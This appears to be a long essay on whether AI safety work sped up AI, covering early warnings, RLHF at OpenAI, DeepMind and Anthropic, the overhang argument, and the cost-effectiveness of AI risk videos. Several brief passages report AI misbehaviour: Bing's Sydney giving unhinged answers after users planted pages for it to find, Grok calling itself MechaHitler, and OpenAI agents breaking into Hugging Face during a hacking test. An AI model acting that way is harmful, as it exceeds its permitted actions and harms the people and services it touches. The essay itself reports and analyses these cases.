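How much bigger must the warnings have made the safety field to pay for lost time? Let g be the field's yearly growth rate and x the number of years by which the warnings brought dangerous AI forward. A field that has grown steadily since it was tiny will, x years earlier, have done only this fraction of the work:

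fraction of work done = 1 ÷ (1 + g)^x

If the field grows 25% a year, a two-year acceleration leaves it with 1 ÷ 1.25² = 64% of the work it would otherwise have finished in time. The warnings still have a net benefit if, without them, the field would have done less than 64% as much work by the later date as it would have with them. The table gives this break-even share for other cases, using growth rates that seemed reasonable from McAleese's counts.

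| Years by which dangerous AI comes sooner | Field grows 25% a year | Field grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | 64% | 44% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |

If the warnings sped up the race by one year, it's easy to believe they were still worth it, since a field without Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the groups they inspired could easily have done less than two-thirds as much work. If they sped it up by five years, they were worth it only if that field would have done less than a third as much, or less than about an eighth if it had been growing quickly.

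Without the early warnings, the field might not have been that small. Most of the safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences seem to come from outside the organised field, and many of their authors presumably became interested because AI started working. They might have taken up safety research anyway, though perhaps with fewer ideas to start from.

The table also gives every year of work equal weight. If work done close to the danger is worth more, as Ord suggested, then losing the last few years is worse than the table shows. But the field may grow mostly because AI improves. In that case, faster AI progress also makes the field grow sooner, so less work is lost.

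Habryka's public record also has a drawback. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses the people giving the warnings of doing their best to accelerate the technology, and counts some of them among the industry's biggest champions. A twenty-year record of concern is less convincing when the companies building AI are part of it, and readers who know about both may conclude that the fear was a sales pitch.

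Although Habryka has spent years building the AI safety community, he finds it pretty plausible that capacity-building has been strongly negative if you count the companies. He also says this isn't obvious, and it's hard to be more confident than he is in either direction.

### Would somebody worse have built it?

Another reply is that AGI was coming anyway, and it's better for it to come from people who have at least heard of the danger than from a trading firm or technology company that never thought about it. This argument is somewhat persuasive in DeepMind's case. Google probably would have become a leader in AI without DeepMind, and buying the company brought in founders who had thought about superintelligence before the topic was popular.

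This argument is weaker for OpenAI. DeepMind was already ahead and putting some resources into safety, so OpenAI added a second company to the race rather than taking the lead from a careless one. If one careless builder has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 10% chance, then two careful ones have a 19% chance between them, assuming their risks are independent. That is almost as high as the careless builder's risk, even before counting any risk added by the two hurrying each other.

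The founders' concern also has to last. Another email from Musk's lawsuit, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, suggests how OpenAI's openness had changed by October 2022. Altman told the board that he wanted to release a small language model that people could run at home, partly to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. You could defend that on safety grounds, since fewer competitors might mean less of a race, but a company that simply wanted fewer competitors would do the same thing.

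Yudkowsky told the New York Times that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the other AI companies' and some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better, but that none of this made a difference. Anyone who thinks careful companies can develop superintelligence safely will disagree with him and give the warnings more credit.

### Did the early start buy time to prepare?

People also make a "hardware overhang" argument that faster progress in the 2010s was safer than it looked. If AI research had gone slowly while chips kept improving, someone could later have made a breakthrough and immediately run it on a huge amount of cheap computing power. If computing costs halve every two years, the same money buys four times as much computing power after four years. A breakthrough might then have taken AI from unimpressive to dangerous very quickly. Because companies started early, people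 saw weaker systems first.

This would be a benefit, but the early start also gave investors a reason to pay for more chips. Successful AI products may therefore have made hardware grow faster, adding to the overhang instead of using it up. Delay would also have given the small safety field more years to grow before anyone built a powerful system.

Vox journalist Dylan Matthews's story suggests why weaker systems might help. As henryaj tells it, Matthews heard the case for worrying about superintelligence at an effective altruism conference in 2015 and didn't take it seriously because it was weird. He has recently written about how wrong he was. The main change since 2015 has been in AI itself.

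If most people are like Matthews, society starts to prepare when AI becomes impressive, so the time it has to prepare is the gap between impressive AI and dangerous AI. Founding DeepMind a few years early would bring both forward and might leave the gap unchanged, which supports Bergal's view. But a race between companies could bring dangerous AI forward by more than impressive AI, leaving less time to prepare.

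### Could they have warned fewer people?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom could have done their research quietly and recruited promising people one at a time, without courting billionaires. The physicist Leo Szilard tried something like this after he realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. As henryaj's essay recounts, he held back his findings and urged colleagues not to spread the idea, and he pushed the American government to build a bomb only once he thought Germany was building one. The essay suggests that the AI safety community should perhaps have begun as Szilard did.

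But Szilard had a technical discovery to hide, while Yudkowsky mostly had an argument that machines could one day become much smarter than people, which science-fiction writers and other futurists were already discussing. Secrecy might have kept the argument from Thiel and Musk for a while, but it would also have kept it from many of the researchers who later worked on the problem. Anyone recruiting privately would still have had to guess which recruits would start a company.

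TIME (2023) reports that Yudkowsky admitted defeat in 2022, having concluded that nobody would make AI safe in time, and then began telling the public not to build it at all. His decision to warn more people isn't good evidence that the early warnings were wise, because the billionaires now know about AI whatever he does. For a similar reason, Bergal expects new capacity-building programmes to speed AI up much less than the old ones may have.

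It's also too early to judge the warnings' overall effect. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call his 2025 book a success only if it helped bring about an international treaty to shut down AI development. If governments ever agree to one, the people who spent twenty years arguing that they should will deserve some of the credit, including for the years when their main effect seemed to be helping to start the race.

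## Did safety researchers inside AI companies speed up AI?

Many of the people who took the early warnings about AI seriously went to work for the companies they worried about. A small team decides how a company trains its models, so a safety-minded person who joins that team can affect a system that millions of people will use. People who want more influence can start their own company.

Placing safety researchers inside AI companies backfires if they mostly help build stronger AI sooner and the safety they add doesn't make up for it. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo argues that alignment researchers played a major part in speeding up AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he saw some of this himself, though he also relies on books and what colleagues told him. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),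 a technique that helped turn language models into chatbots.

### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. That teaches it to continue a document, not to do what someone asks. Given a request for five ideas, it might write more requests instead.

It's hard to write down exactly what makes an answer good, but people can often tell which of two answers they prefer. RLHF trains a model on those preferences. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into a version called InstructGPT. They had three steps:

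1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The data for this step covered about 13,000 requests.
2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same request, for about 33,000 requests. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 requests. The reward model scored its answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

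In the usual version of the method, the scores translate into predicted preferences like this:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is 73%. With a lead of two points, it is 88%.

Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced this kind of training. He went to OpenAI to work on alignment and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to an interview by Filan (2021). *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes him calling RLHF a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems, such as debate, which is meant for questions where people can't judge an AI's answer unaided.

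InstructGPT was both safer and easier to sell than GPT-3. Raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where a model should use only the text it has been given, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, an improvement that made it both more honest and a better product.

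Ngo cites the first of these results as evidence of how much RLHF mattered, but he mistakenly says the larger model had already learned from examples of good answers. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with ordinary GPT-3, so the result reflects all three steps. A fairer measure of the last two steps is that InstructGPT beat a version trained with only the first about 73% of the time. That's a real improvement, but it doesn't show that human feedback alone can make up for a hundredfold difference in size.

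Beth Barnes, another researcher, objected that InstructGPT had probably learned to please the particular people who rated it. This may explain some of its success, but in a preliminary test, raters who had supplied no training data preferred it about as often as the original raters did.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

RLHF needs a model that is already fairly capable. Dario Amodei, who then ran OpenAI's safety team and now runs Anthropic, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough that people could have a meaningful conversation with it about human values. Ngo says this was a large part of Amodei's argument for building GPT-2 and then GPT-3, which he arranged to train on 10,000 graphics processors. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, supported him. As far as Ngo knows, Christiano opposed this inside the company, but Ngo could find no public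 criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while he worked there.

By 2021 John Schulman's team at OpenAI was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Schulman gave Ngo a safety argument for it, roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A researcher from the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training. A commenter on Ngo's post, who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, remembered telling everyone involved at the time that the honesty argument was obviously bad.

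DeepMind paid little attention to GPT-2, partly because its leaders expected general intelligence to come from agents that act in a real or simulated world. Then Irving arrived from OpenAI and urged his new colleagues to take language models seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis had thought RLHF was too easy to work, but afterwards said you needed it to build a real chatbot.

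Anthropic's researchers wanted to train a general language assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, as a way to study alignment. In their first paper, they argued that language models had become capable enough for people to work on alignment directly. Ngo finds this absurd, because the researchers were building a new kind of AI system so that they would have something to align.

### Weeks or years?

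Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he still stood behind his reasons for working on RLHF, but that he didn't think all research on it was automatically good. Oliver Habryka disagreed at length in the comments.

Habryka thought RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other capabilities-focused company that had set up its own RLHF training. His argument leaves out DeepMind's Sparrow, but Irving, who worked on it, had also come from OpenAI, so Sparrow isn't much evidence that others would have developed RLHF independently.

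Christiano replied that the model underneath ChatGPT was far better than the original GPT-3, and that training it on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. He argued that people were bound to notice how capable language models had become, probably by the time GPT-4 came out. He also thought Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway, because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

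Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, soon provided a rough test. It gave some fairly unhinged answers, which Habryka took as a sign of what happens without RLHF. He relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft hadn't used it. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. This makes it a poor comparison with ChatGPT, though it is still some evidence for Habryka's view.

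198Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than about its causes. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was eight to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI and saw some chance of a much fiercer race. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF would be at least four to eight weeks.

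If the safety field grows by 25% a year, bringing dangerous AI forward by 16 weeks means the field gets about 7% less done in time. Bringing it forward by a week reduces the work done by less than half a percent. RLHF could easily be worth that loss if what researchers learned from it helps with much more capable systems, but it isn't worth even a week if it only makes today's chatbots more polite.

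Scaling may have done far more harm than RLHF. Christiano himself thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was their involvement in training language models at all. One commenter on Ngo's post estimated that the safety community had sped up AI by two to four years at most in total. At four years, the same field would lose 59% of its work. Nobody has shown that the true figure is that high, but a critic of safety researchers at AI companies could accept everything Christiano says about RLHF and still have a strong case.

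The comments also led Ngo to withdraw part of that case. He had criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which described how language models improve as they get bigger and train on more data. One commenter replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and another said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it.

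### When everyone is someone else

People at all three companies could say that if they didn't build a chatbot, someone else would. Ngo replies that this other person was often another safety researcher making the same excuse.

Suppose three teams are about to build the same thing. Each calculates that dropping out would delay it by only a month, because the other two would carry on, so all three build it. If all three had refused, it would have taken another two years. Each team is right about its own effect, but their estimates add up to only three months of the 24-month delay.

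The length of the delay would have depended on what other organizations did. Another commenter pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many universities would have continued AI research, though probably more slowly and with less focus on AGI.

Ngo concludes that the line between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. *Safetywashing*, a study that one of its researchers described in the comments, provides some evidence for this. About half of the safety benchmarks it examined, including those that measure how well a model fits human preferences, correlated strongly with general capabilities, which makes it easy to present progress on capabilities as progress on safety. The correlation doesn't prove that safety work caused the progress on capabilities, since a more capable model may do better on a safety test without any help from safety researchers.

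Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He objects to trusting people with great power when they keep finding clever reasons to do what they already wanted. But as one commenter replied, the people he criticises mostly accept that speed has downsides and think other benefits outweigh them. To show that they failed by their own standards, he would have to weigh those benefits too. Ngo answers that such comparisons are too easy to skew in your own favour. That is a good reason to distrust the insiders' estimates, but it doesn't establish that their work backfired.

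Ngo also moved somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. He said this was because of an exchange about an early paper on using RLHF to summarise text. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised the paper, and Yudkowsky explained that he liked it because the researchers had realised the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured by how much.

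The most detailed defence came from Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change his own career if those choices made things worse, but he isn't convinced they did.

Marks thinks it made sense to try RLHF before debate. If researchers had skipped RLHF and debate had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the arguments between AI systems had helped or whether the human ratings alone were responsible. He also expects almost any real progress on alignment to make AI easier to sell, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment failures. If he is right, we can't tell whether developing RLHF was a mistake just from the fact that it helped ChatGPT succeed.

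Raemon answered that companies will fix the obvious faults anyway, because customers complain about them. Fixing them sooner brings the next, more dangerous model sooner, without adding time to work on problems that nobody can see yet. On this view, safety researchers should mostly leave alone the problems whose solutions are commercially useful. Another commenter thought this went too far, because a fault obvious enough for a company to fix may not be nearly obvious enough to make the world stop and wait for a solution.

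Refusing to help is also hard on the people who refuse. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed giving language models a scratchpad for their reasoning, along with other ways to improve their results. The group saw that these ideas would speed up capabilities, so it published nothing about them and worked on theory instead. Kulveit says the group got almost no credit and had trouble raising money and keeping people. Ngo thinks a community that gave credit for restraint would achieve more in the long run. Claims of restraint are hard to check, though, because anyone can say they withheld a brilliant idea.

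### Testing the overhang argument

Some safety researchers at the companies defended speeding up AI on the grounds that faster progress now prevents a sudden jump later (the overhang argument). Christiano thought it would be significantly better if the training run that produces transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a company already spending heavily has less room for a sudden jump.

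A simple hypothetical shows when this works. Suppose that at today's chip prices, a training run would cost $1 billion for impressive AI and $40 billion for dangerous AI, and that chip prices halve every two years. Companies spend little until a race begins, then spend $1 billion on a training run in the first year and $10 billion in the second. After that, investors either refuse to fund a more expensive run or are so impressed that they fund a $100 billion run in the third year.

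| | Race starts now | Race starts in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Impressive AI arrives | Year 0 | Year 4 |
| Dangerous AI arrives if spending stops at $10 billion | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| Dangerous AI arrives if spending reaches $100 billion | Year 2 | Year 5 |

With the $10 billion limit, the overhang argument is strong. Waiting four years delays dangerous AI by only one year and cuts the warning time between impressive and dangerous AI from four years to one. Without the limit, waiting delays dangerous AI by three years and shortens the warning time by only one year. Starting early then looks much worse, unless a year of work on impressive AI is worth more than three years of earlier preparation.

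So far, the real world seems closer to the second version. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Early success persuaded investors to spend more. One commenter thought chip factories were already at capacity, so extra money couldn't quickly buy more or better chips. If that lasts, the limit in the first version could still appear, but at a much higher level of spending.

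Ngo's broader complaint is that people defended speeding up whatever they happened to be working on, and assumed that something else would hold AI back later. That assumption fails if people speed up every part of the process. Someone working on algorithms, for example, could point to the shortage of chips. But Ngo remembers Sam Altman arguing that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang, and later hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

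AI systems that improve their own software could cause a sudden jump in capabilities even without new chips, and many safety researchers now take this possibility seriously. Ngo thinks it defeats the overhang argument. One commenter disagreed, arguing that self-improvement would also be slower if it began when fewer chips were available. Another replied that self-improvement now seems most likely to begin just as investment in chips is growing fastest, which would make the earlier efforts to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible.

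### Anthropic as a bet

In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, saying they would put safety first. Starting a company was a more leveraged bet than joining a safety team, because the founders could decide what the whole company did. They could also do safety research on the most capable models and hope that rivals would copy their precautions. But they also added another company to the AI race.

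Whether this is a good bet depends on three guesses. Let q be the chance that the careful company is in the lead when the most dangerous systems arrive. Let d be how much lower the risk of catastrophe is if it leads instead of a careless rival, and let a be the risk it adds by making everyone hurry. The bet reduces risk when

q × d > a

If the careful company has a one in three chance of leading, and its leadership would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, founding it is worthwhile only if the extra racing adds less than about 3.3 percentage points of risk. The case for founding it would be stronger if rivals copied its safety practices. It would look weaker if commercial pressure made the company less careful, because its leadership would then reduce the risk by less while the racing added just as much.

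Harsh critics call Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists, since several of them had worked on GPT-2 or GPT-3 before starting a competitor. Ngo similarly says that Amodei, while at OpenAI, helped create the race that Amodei now says Anthropic has to win. Ngo also says Anthropic's staff sometimes justify their work as promoting alignment and sometimes as beating OpenAI or China. These reasons can conflict. For example, publishing a training method that makes Claude safer and more capable might help every company's alignment work, but it would also help Anthropic's rivals catch up.

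Anthropic's best-known act of restraint was holding back Claude. Amodei has said that the company had a working version before ChatGPT came out and didn't release it for fear of speeding up the race. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this. One commenter wanted confirmation from someone with less of a stake, and thought that if the story is true, Anthropic may have given up the chance to make the chatbot that became a household name. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Holding back Claude may have delayed the rush of investment by a few months, but it probably also left Anthropic with less influence over politicians and the public.

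Marks says his work isn't mainly meant to help Anthropic beat its rivals. When he considers a project, he asks whether it would be good for every AI company to know the results. He has been publishing less lately, which he admits may be a bad sign by that test. Some of the unpublished work involves company secrets, and some would make AI models more commercially valuable.

He thinks safety research has already made things better. Today's AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and many write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Ngo agrees that some things have gone much better than expected, but thinks this was mostly luck. They can't easily settle this, because nobody can rerun the last ten years without the safety researchers.

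### How much can insiders change?

Marks thinks the original strategy of sending safety-minded people into AI companies to exert political pressure is weak, and he expects employees to lose influence quickly as AI does more of the research. At Anthropic, he says, managers generally respond well to good arguments from safety staff, and many people who work on capabilities already care about safety, so one more safety-minded person makes little difference. He adds that if managers have only tricked him into thinking they are reasonable, they will probably trick a newcomer too.

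He therefore thinks anyone trying to improve the world is very unlikely to do best by speeding up their favourite AI company. He would rather they worked for independent research groups, government institutes or the companies' safety teams, though he expects some people already on those teams would do more good outside the companies.

Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 remembers the company guiding researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. After months of internal pressure, researchers could acknowledge the risk more freely in public. Insiders changed how the company talked about AI, which outsiders couldn't easily have done, but not how fast it built it.

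The record at OpenAI is less encouraging. One commenter thought the safety side had won only two of the company's main political battles, one of which was stopping OpenAI from becoming a fully for-profit company. The commenter's list also included the board's failed attempt to fire Altman and the creation and later closure of a team for aligning superintelligence. Many employees had supported Altman against the board, so having safety-minded people in powerful positions wasn't enough when most of their colleagues disagreed.

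Daniel Kokotajlo had more influence after leaving OpenAI than while doing governance work there. He resigned and warned the public about the company, and people listened partly because he had worked there. Kulveit pointed out that a wiser Kokotajlo who never joined might have struggled to get anyone's attention. Ngo, who also worked at OpenAI, thinks the experience taught him and Kokotajlo to deal with people whose stated motives can't be trusted, but that most alignment researchers there got worse at it. Joining a company in order to resign and warn the public about it is therefore risky, because many people who join will come to share the company's views.

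Accidents may influence companies more than employees do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Raemon expects chief executives and politicians to take notice after events like this. When a company pauses training after such an accident, the accident explains the decision at least as well as pressure from its safety staff does. The staff may still matter a great deal if they have already worked out what the company should do before it resumes training.

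## What have public campaigns about AI risk achieved?

Voters, customers and politicians can put pressure on AI companies, and campaigners have spent years trying to get them to do it. A campaign can get people's attention, change what they believe, win their support for a policy, or lead them to act, for example by writing to a politician or changing career.

A campaign that gets a lot of attention may still prompt little action. In 2025 a small YouTube channel called Siliconversations urged viewers to email their political representatives, using a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes videos about AI risk, discussed the results in a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), an analysis of AI safety videos by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen. He counted about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. A video ControlAI made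 with a much bigger channel, Rational Animations, got 1.4 million views but far fewer emails, less than one for every 700 views. Trazzi thinks the small channel did better because its whole video was about sending the email. Nobody seems to have measured whether the emails changed any politician's mind.

### Letters, forecasts and a bestseller

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading company paused, and Musk launched the AI company xAI the same year.

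Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to reach people who thought only cranks worried about this. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed. The statement contained no specific demands, so they could sign it without changing anything at their companies, and it is hard to say what would have counted as success beyond making the worry more respectable.

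Later campaigns went into much more detail. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story about how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. In one ending AI kills everyone, and in another the United States slows down. They wrote it mainly for people who follow AI or make AI policy. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

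The book's authors have since got the attention of at least one senator, Bernie Sanders, who met them at MIRI's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. But Sanders has opposed unaccountable billionaires throughout his career, so he may have been easy to persuade that some of them were building something dangerous.

Transformer also describes a clearer case of someone changing what he did. John Sherman had worked in television and video for decades and knew nothing about AI until he read an article Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in 2023. He now runs a YouTube channel called the AI Risk Network and a non-profit that explains the risk of extinction to ordinary people.

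### How half a warning spreads

A warning about superintelligence can lose accuracy as people pass it on, because the claim that AI will be immensely powerful spreads more easily than the claim that nobody yet knows how to control it. Anyone can see AI's progress by trying the latest model, and investors like hearing about it. The claim about control takes longer to explain, and it can seem wrong to people whose chatbot mostly does what they ask.

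Suppose that each time people repeat the warning, they pass on the claim about AI's power 95% of the time and the claim about control 75% of the time, independently. After four retellings, 26% of the audience hears both claims and 56% hears only that AI will be powerful. Even if the original warning was accurate, most of the audience hears something closer to an advertisement for AI.

Experts can also pick up a distorted version of the arguments about AI risk. Some people in the field complain that outreach to machine-learning researchers forced the arguments into the format of an ordinary research paper, and that readers came away thinking alignment meant teaching AI moral philosophy or could be solved with a bit more human feedback.

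Uncertainty also gets lost in public campaigns. The forecast in *AI 2027* depends heavily on its authors' own guesses, and critics argue that the modelling choices largely determine the result regardless of the data. 80,000 Hours made a video about the scenario for its YouTube channel, AI in Context, and one critic complained that the video left out these caveats. Adding them near the end wouldn't have helped much, since the average view lasted about ten minutes, less than a third of the video.

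But people can also fully understand a warning and respond by speeding AI up. The best example is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that controlling systems much smarter than people was an unsolved problem. He also argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, protect its AI secrets from spies and build the largest data centres at home. He then started an investment fund based on his forecasts, and by the following year it managed more than $1 billion.

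A reader who believed every word of Aschenbrenner's warning could sensibly buy shares in chip companies and lobby the government to race China. Whether the warning backfired depends partly on whether you agree with him that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than a race. He also wanted better security at AI companies, as do many people who oppose racing.

It's unclear how much difference the essays made. Investors were already putting a lot of money into AI, and when a fund buys existing shares, most of the money goes to the previous owners rather than to new data centres. The United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, so the rivalry wasn't new either.

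Even a warning against racing to build AI can lead people to think about the race. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When they discussed pausing AI development, Vance worried that China wouldn't pause too. *AI 2027* had reached one of the most powerful people in the world, but there is no sign that it won his support for slowing down.

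### What does a minute of attention cost?

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to help donors compare AI safety projects, and they started with YouTube because viewing figures are easy to get. Their formula amounts to this:

adjusted minutes per dollar = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message ÷ cost

The last three terms before the cost are weights for quality:

- Audience is 1 for a random person anywhere in the world, and higher for people with more influence or a better chance of working on the problem.
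- Fidelity compares how well a minute of the video gets an important message across with an average minute by Robert Miles, who has made AI safety videos for about ten years.
- Message runs from −1 to 1, depending on how well the video's message fits what the evaluator wants people to hear. Someone who values a call to pause AI half as much as a call to change career would give the pause video 0.5.

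To calculate cost, Abramovitch and Chen add a fair wage for anyone who works unpaid and subtract income from adverts and sponsors. They found that good channels provide about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimate that a Super Bowl advert would provide about 24. They tripled that figure because American viewers have more influence than average, and it excludes the cost of making the advert.

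The results are sensitive to assumptions about watch time and quality, as Trazzi's short TikTok clips show. Abramovitch and Chen underestimated how long people had watched the clips, and Trazzi also thought the quality weight they gave the clips was far too low.

| Estimate for Trazzi's clips | Minutes per dollar | Quality weight | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 18 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
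| With his viewing figures | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| With his viewing figures and weight | 160 | 1.0 | 160 |

The clips are worse value than a Super Bowl advert with the published weight, even after correcting the viewing figures, but about as good as the good channels with Trazzi's weight. Most of the difference comes from fidelity, which Abramovitch put at 0.1 and Trazzi at 0.45. Abramovitch thinks clips from other people's podcasts don't get a message across well. Trazzi replies that most of his viewing time comes from clips long enough for someone to finish explaining an idea. Trazzi first rated their fidelity at 0.9 but halved it, partly because another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok are that attentive.

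The audience weight makes a large difference for Robert Miles, who got 12 to Rational Animations' 4. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people, nearly all of whom he met at two San Francisco hangouts, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Their answers are some evidence that Miles brings people into the field, but asking this group is a poor way to find out whether Rational Animations has changed how anyone votes.

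Counting minutes also favours long videos. Abramovitch said he would want five or six million one-hour views before preferring them to 100 million two-minute views. He therefore values a one-hour view at about 17 to 20 two-minute views, while his formula counts it as 30. A commenter who ranked the channels by views per dollar put Trazzi's clips first, with 217, and AI in Context second, with 36.

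Subtracting income from costs raises the scores of channels that earn money. The podcast *Cognitive Revolution* cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000, so the formula divides by only $250,000, which triples its score. A channel that exactly covered its costs would get an infinite score, even though it might have no use for a donation. This partly explains why two channels that earn money ranked near the top.

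Some of the data were also badly wrong. Miles pointed out that the estimate put his costs at $1 million, though he had received about $300,000 in grants. The estimate also left out his videos for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. Including them would raise his viewing time from about 32 million minutes to 144 million. Correcting both would improve his result roughly fifteenfold. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles gave up to make videos, and that a full count would also need Computerphile's costs.

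Abramovitch and Chen did at least publish their numbers, so people could correct them, and invited readers to put in their own weights. A donor can learn from the exercise that a channel is very expensive for the viewing it gets, but not whether reaching a million teenagers on TikTok is worth more than reaching a few thousand computer scientists.

### Why most videos achieve little

In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd said they wanted the channel to inform, entertain and energise people about the risks of transformative AI and how people could respond. The team expected its *AI 2027* video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, but it had 8.9 million by December 2025.

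The same team's next major video, made in much the same way, was about an incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. It cost slightly more than the *AI 2027* video and took about as much staff time. It was still a hit, but had only 2.7 million views by December. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) later put the total at over three million. Using the December figures and counting staff time as a cost, each dollar spent on the Grok video bought about 144 minutes of viewing, less than a third of the roughly 525 minutes for *AI 2027*.

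Returns vary so much partly because sites like YouTube promote videos that are already doing well, which turns small differences in quality or luck into large differences in views. Suppose a site shows a video to a few people, then to more if they keep watching. If each round of viewers is 1.5 times the size of the last, the audience grows 58-fold in ten rounds, compared with sixfold if each round is 1.2 times the size.

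Suppose a funder pays for twenty videos. One gets nine million views, three get 500,000 each and the other sixteen get 20,000 each. The funder may be delighted with the mean of over 500,000 views, but the typical video got 20,000. The typical result is a better guide for someone planning a single video, unless there is good reason to think theirs will be unusual.

AI in Context had several advantages. It hired professional crews, its producer came from film, its presenter had acted, and 80,000 Hours advertised the *AI 2027* video to 500,000 newsletter subscribers. A newcomer who copies the format without them shouldn't expect the same audience. Abramovitch and Chen's ranking could also mislead newcomers, because it compares only channels that people had heard of. One commenter noted that a fair estimate of the strategy would have to include people who tried making videos and gave up.

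A few long shots may still be worth funding. The host of *Doom Debates*, which ranked near the bottom, argued that much of the show's value is its chance of becoming a major influence. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would claim it. He suggests starting with small grants and giving more to whatever works, which is sensible if the funder knows what counts as success.

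### From viewers to recruits

80,000 Hours doesn't know what its videos have achieved. It tracks viewing time but has little information about who watches or whether they do anything differently, and it hasn't decided what it wants viewers to do. It roughly guesses that an hour of watching is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour of reading its website. At the low end, the 1.4 million hours people spent watching the *AI 2027* video would be worth about 4,700 hours of reading.

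80,000 Hours has better evidence for its job board, because placements can be counted. It surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements that it attributes to the board, though some of those people would have found the jobs anyway. It cut its spending on paid digital adverts and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact, but later doubled its video team. Making good videos may be worthwhile even when buying adverts and sponsorships isn't.

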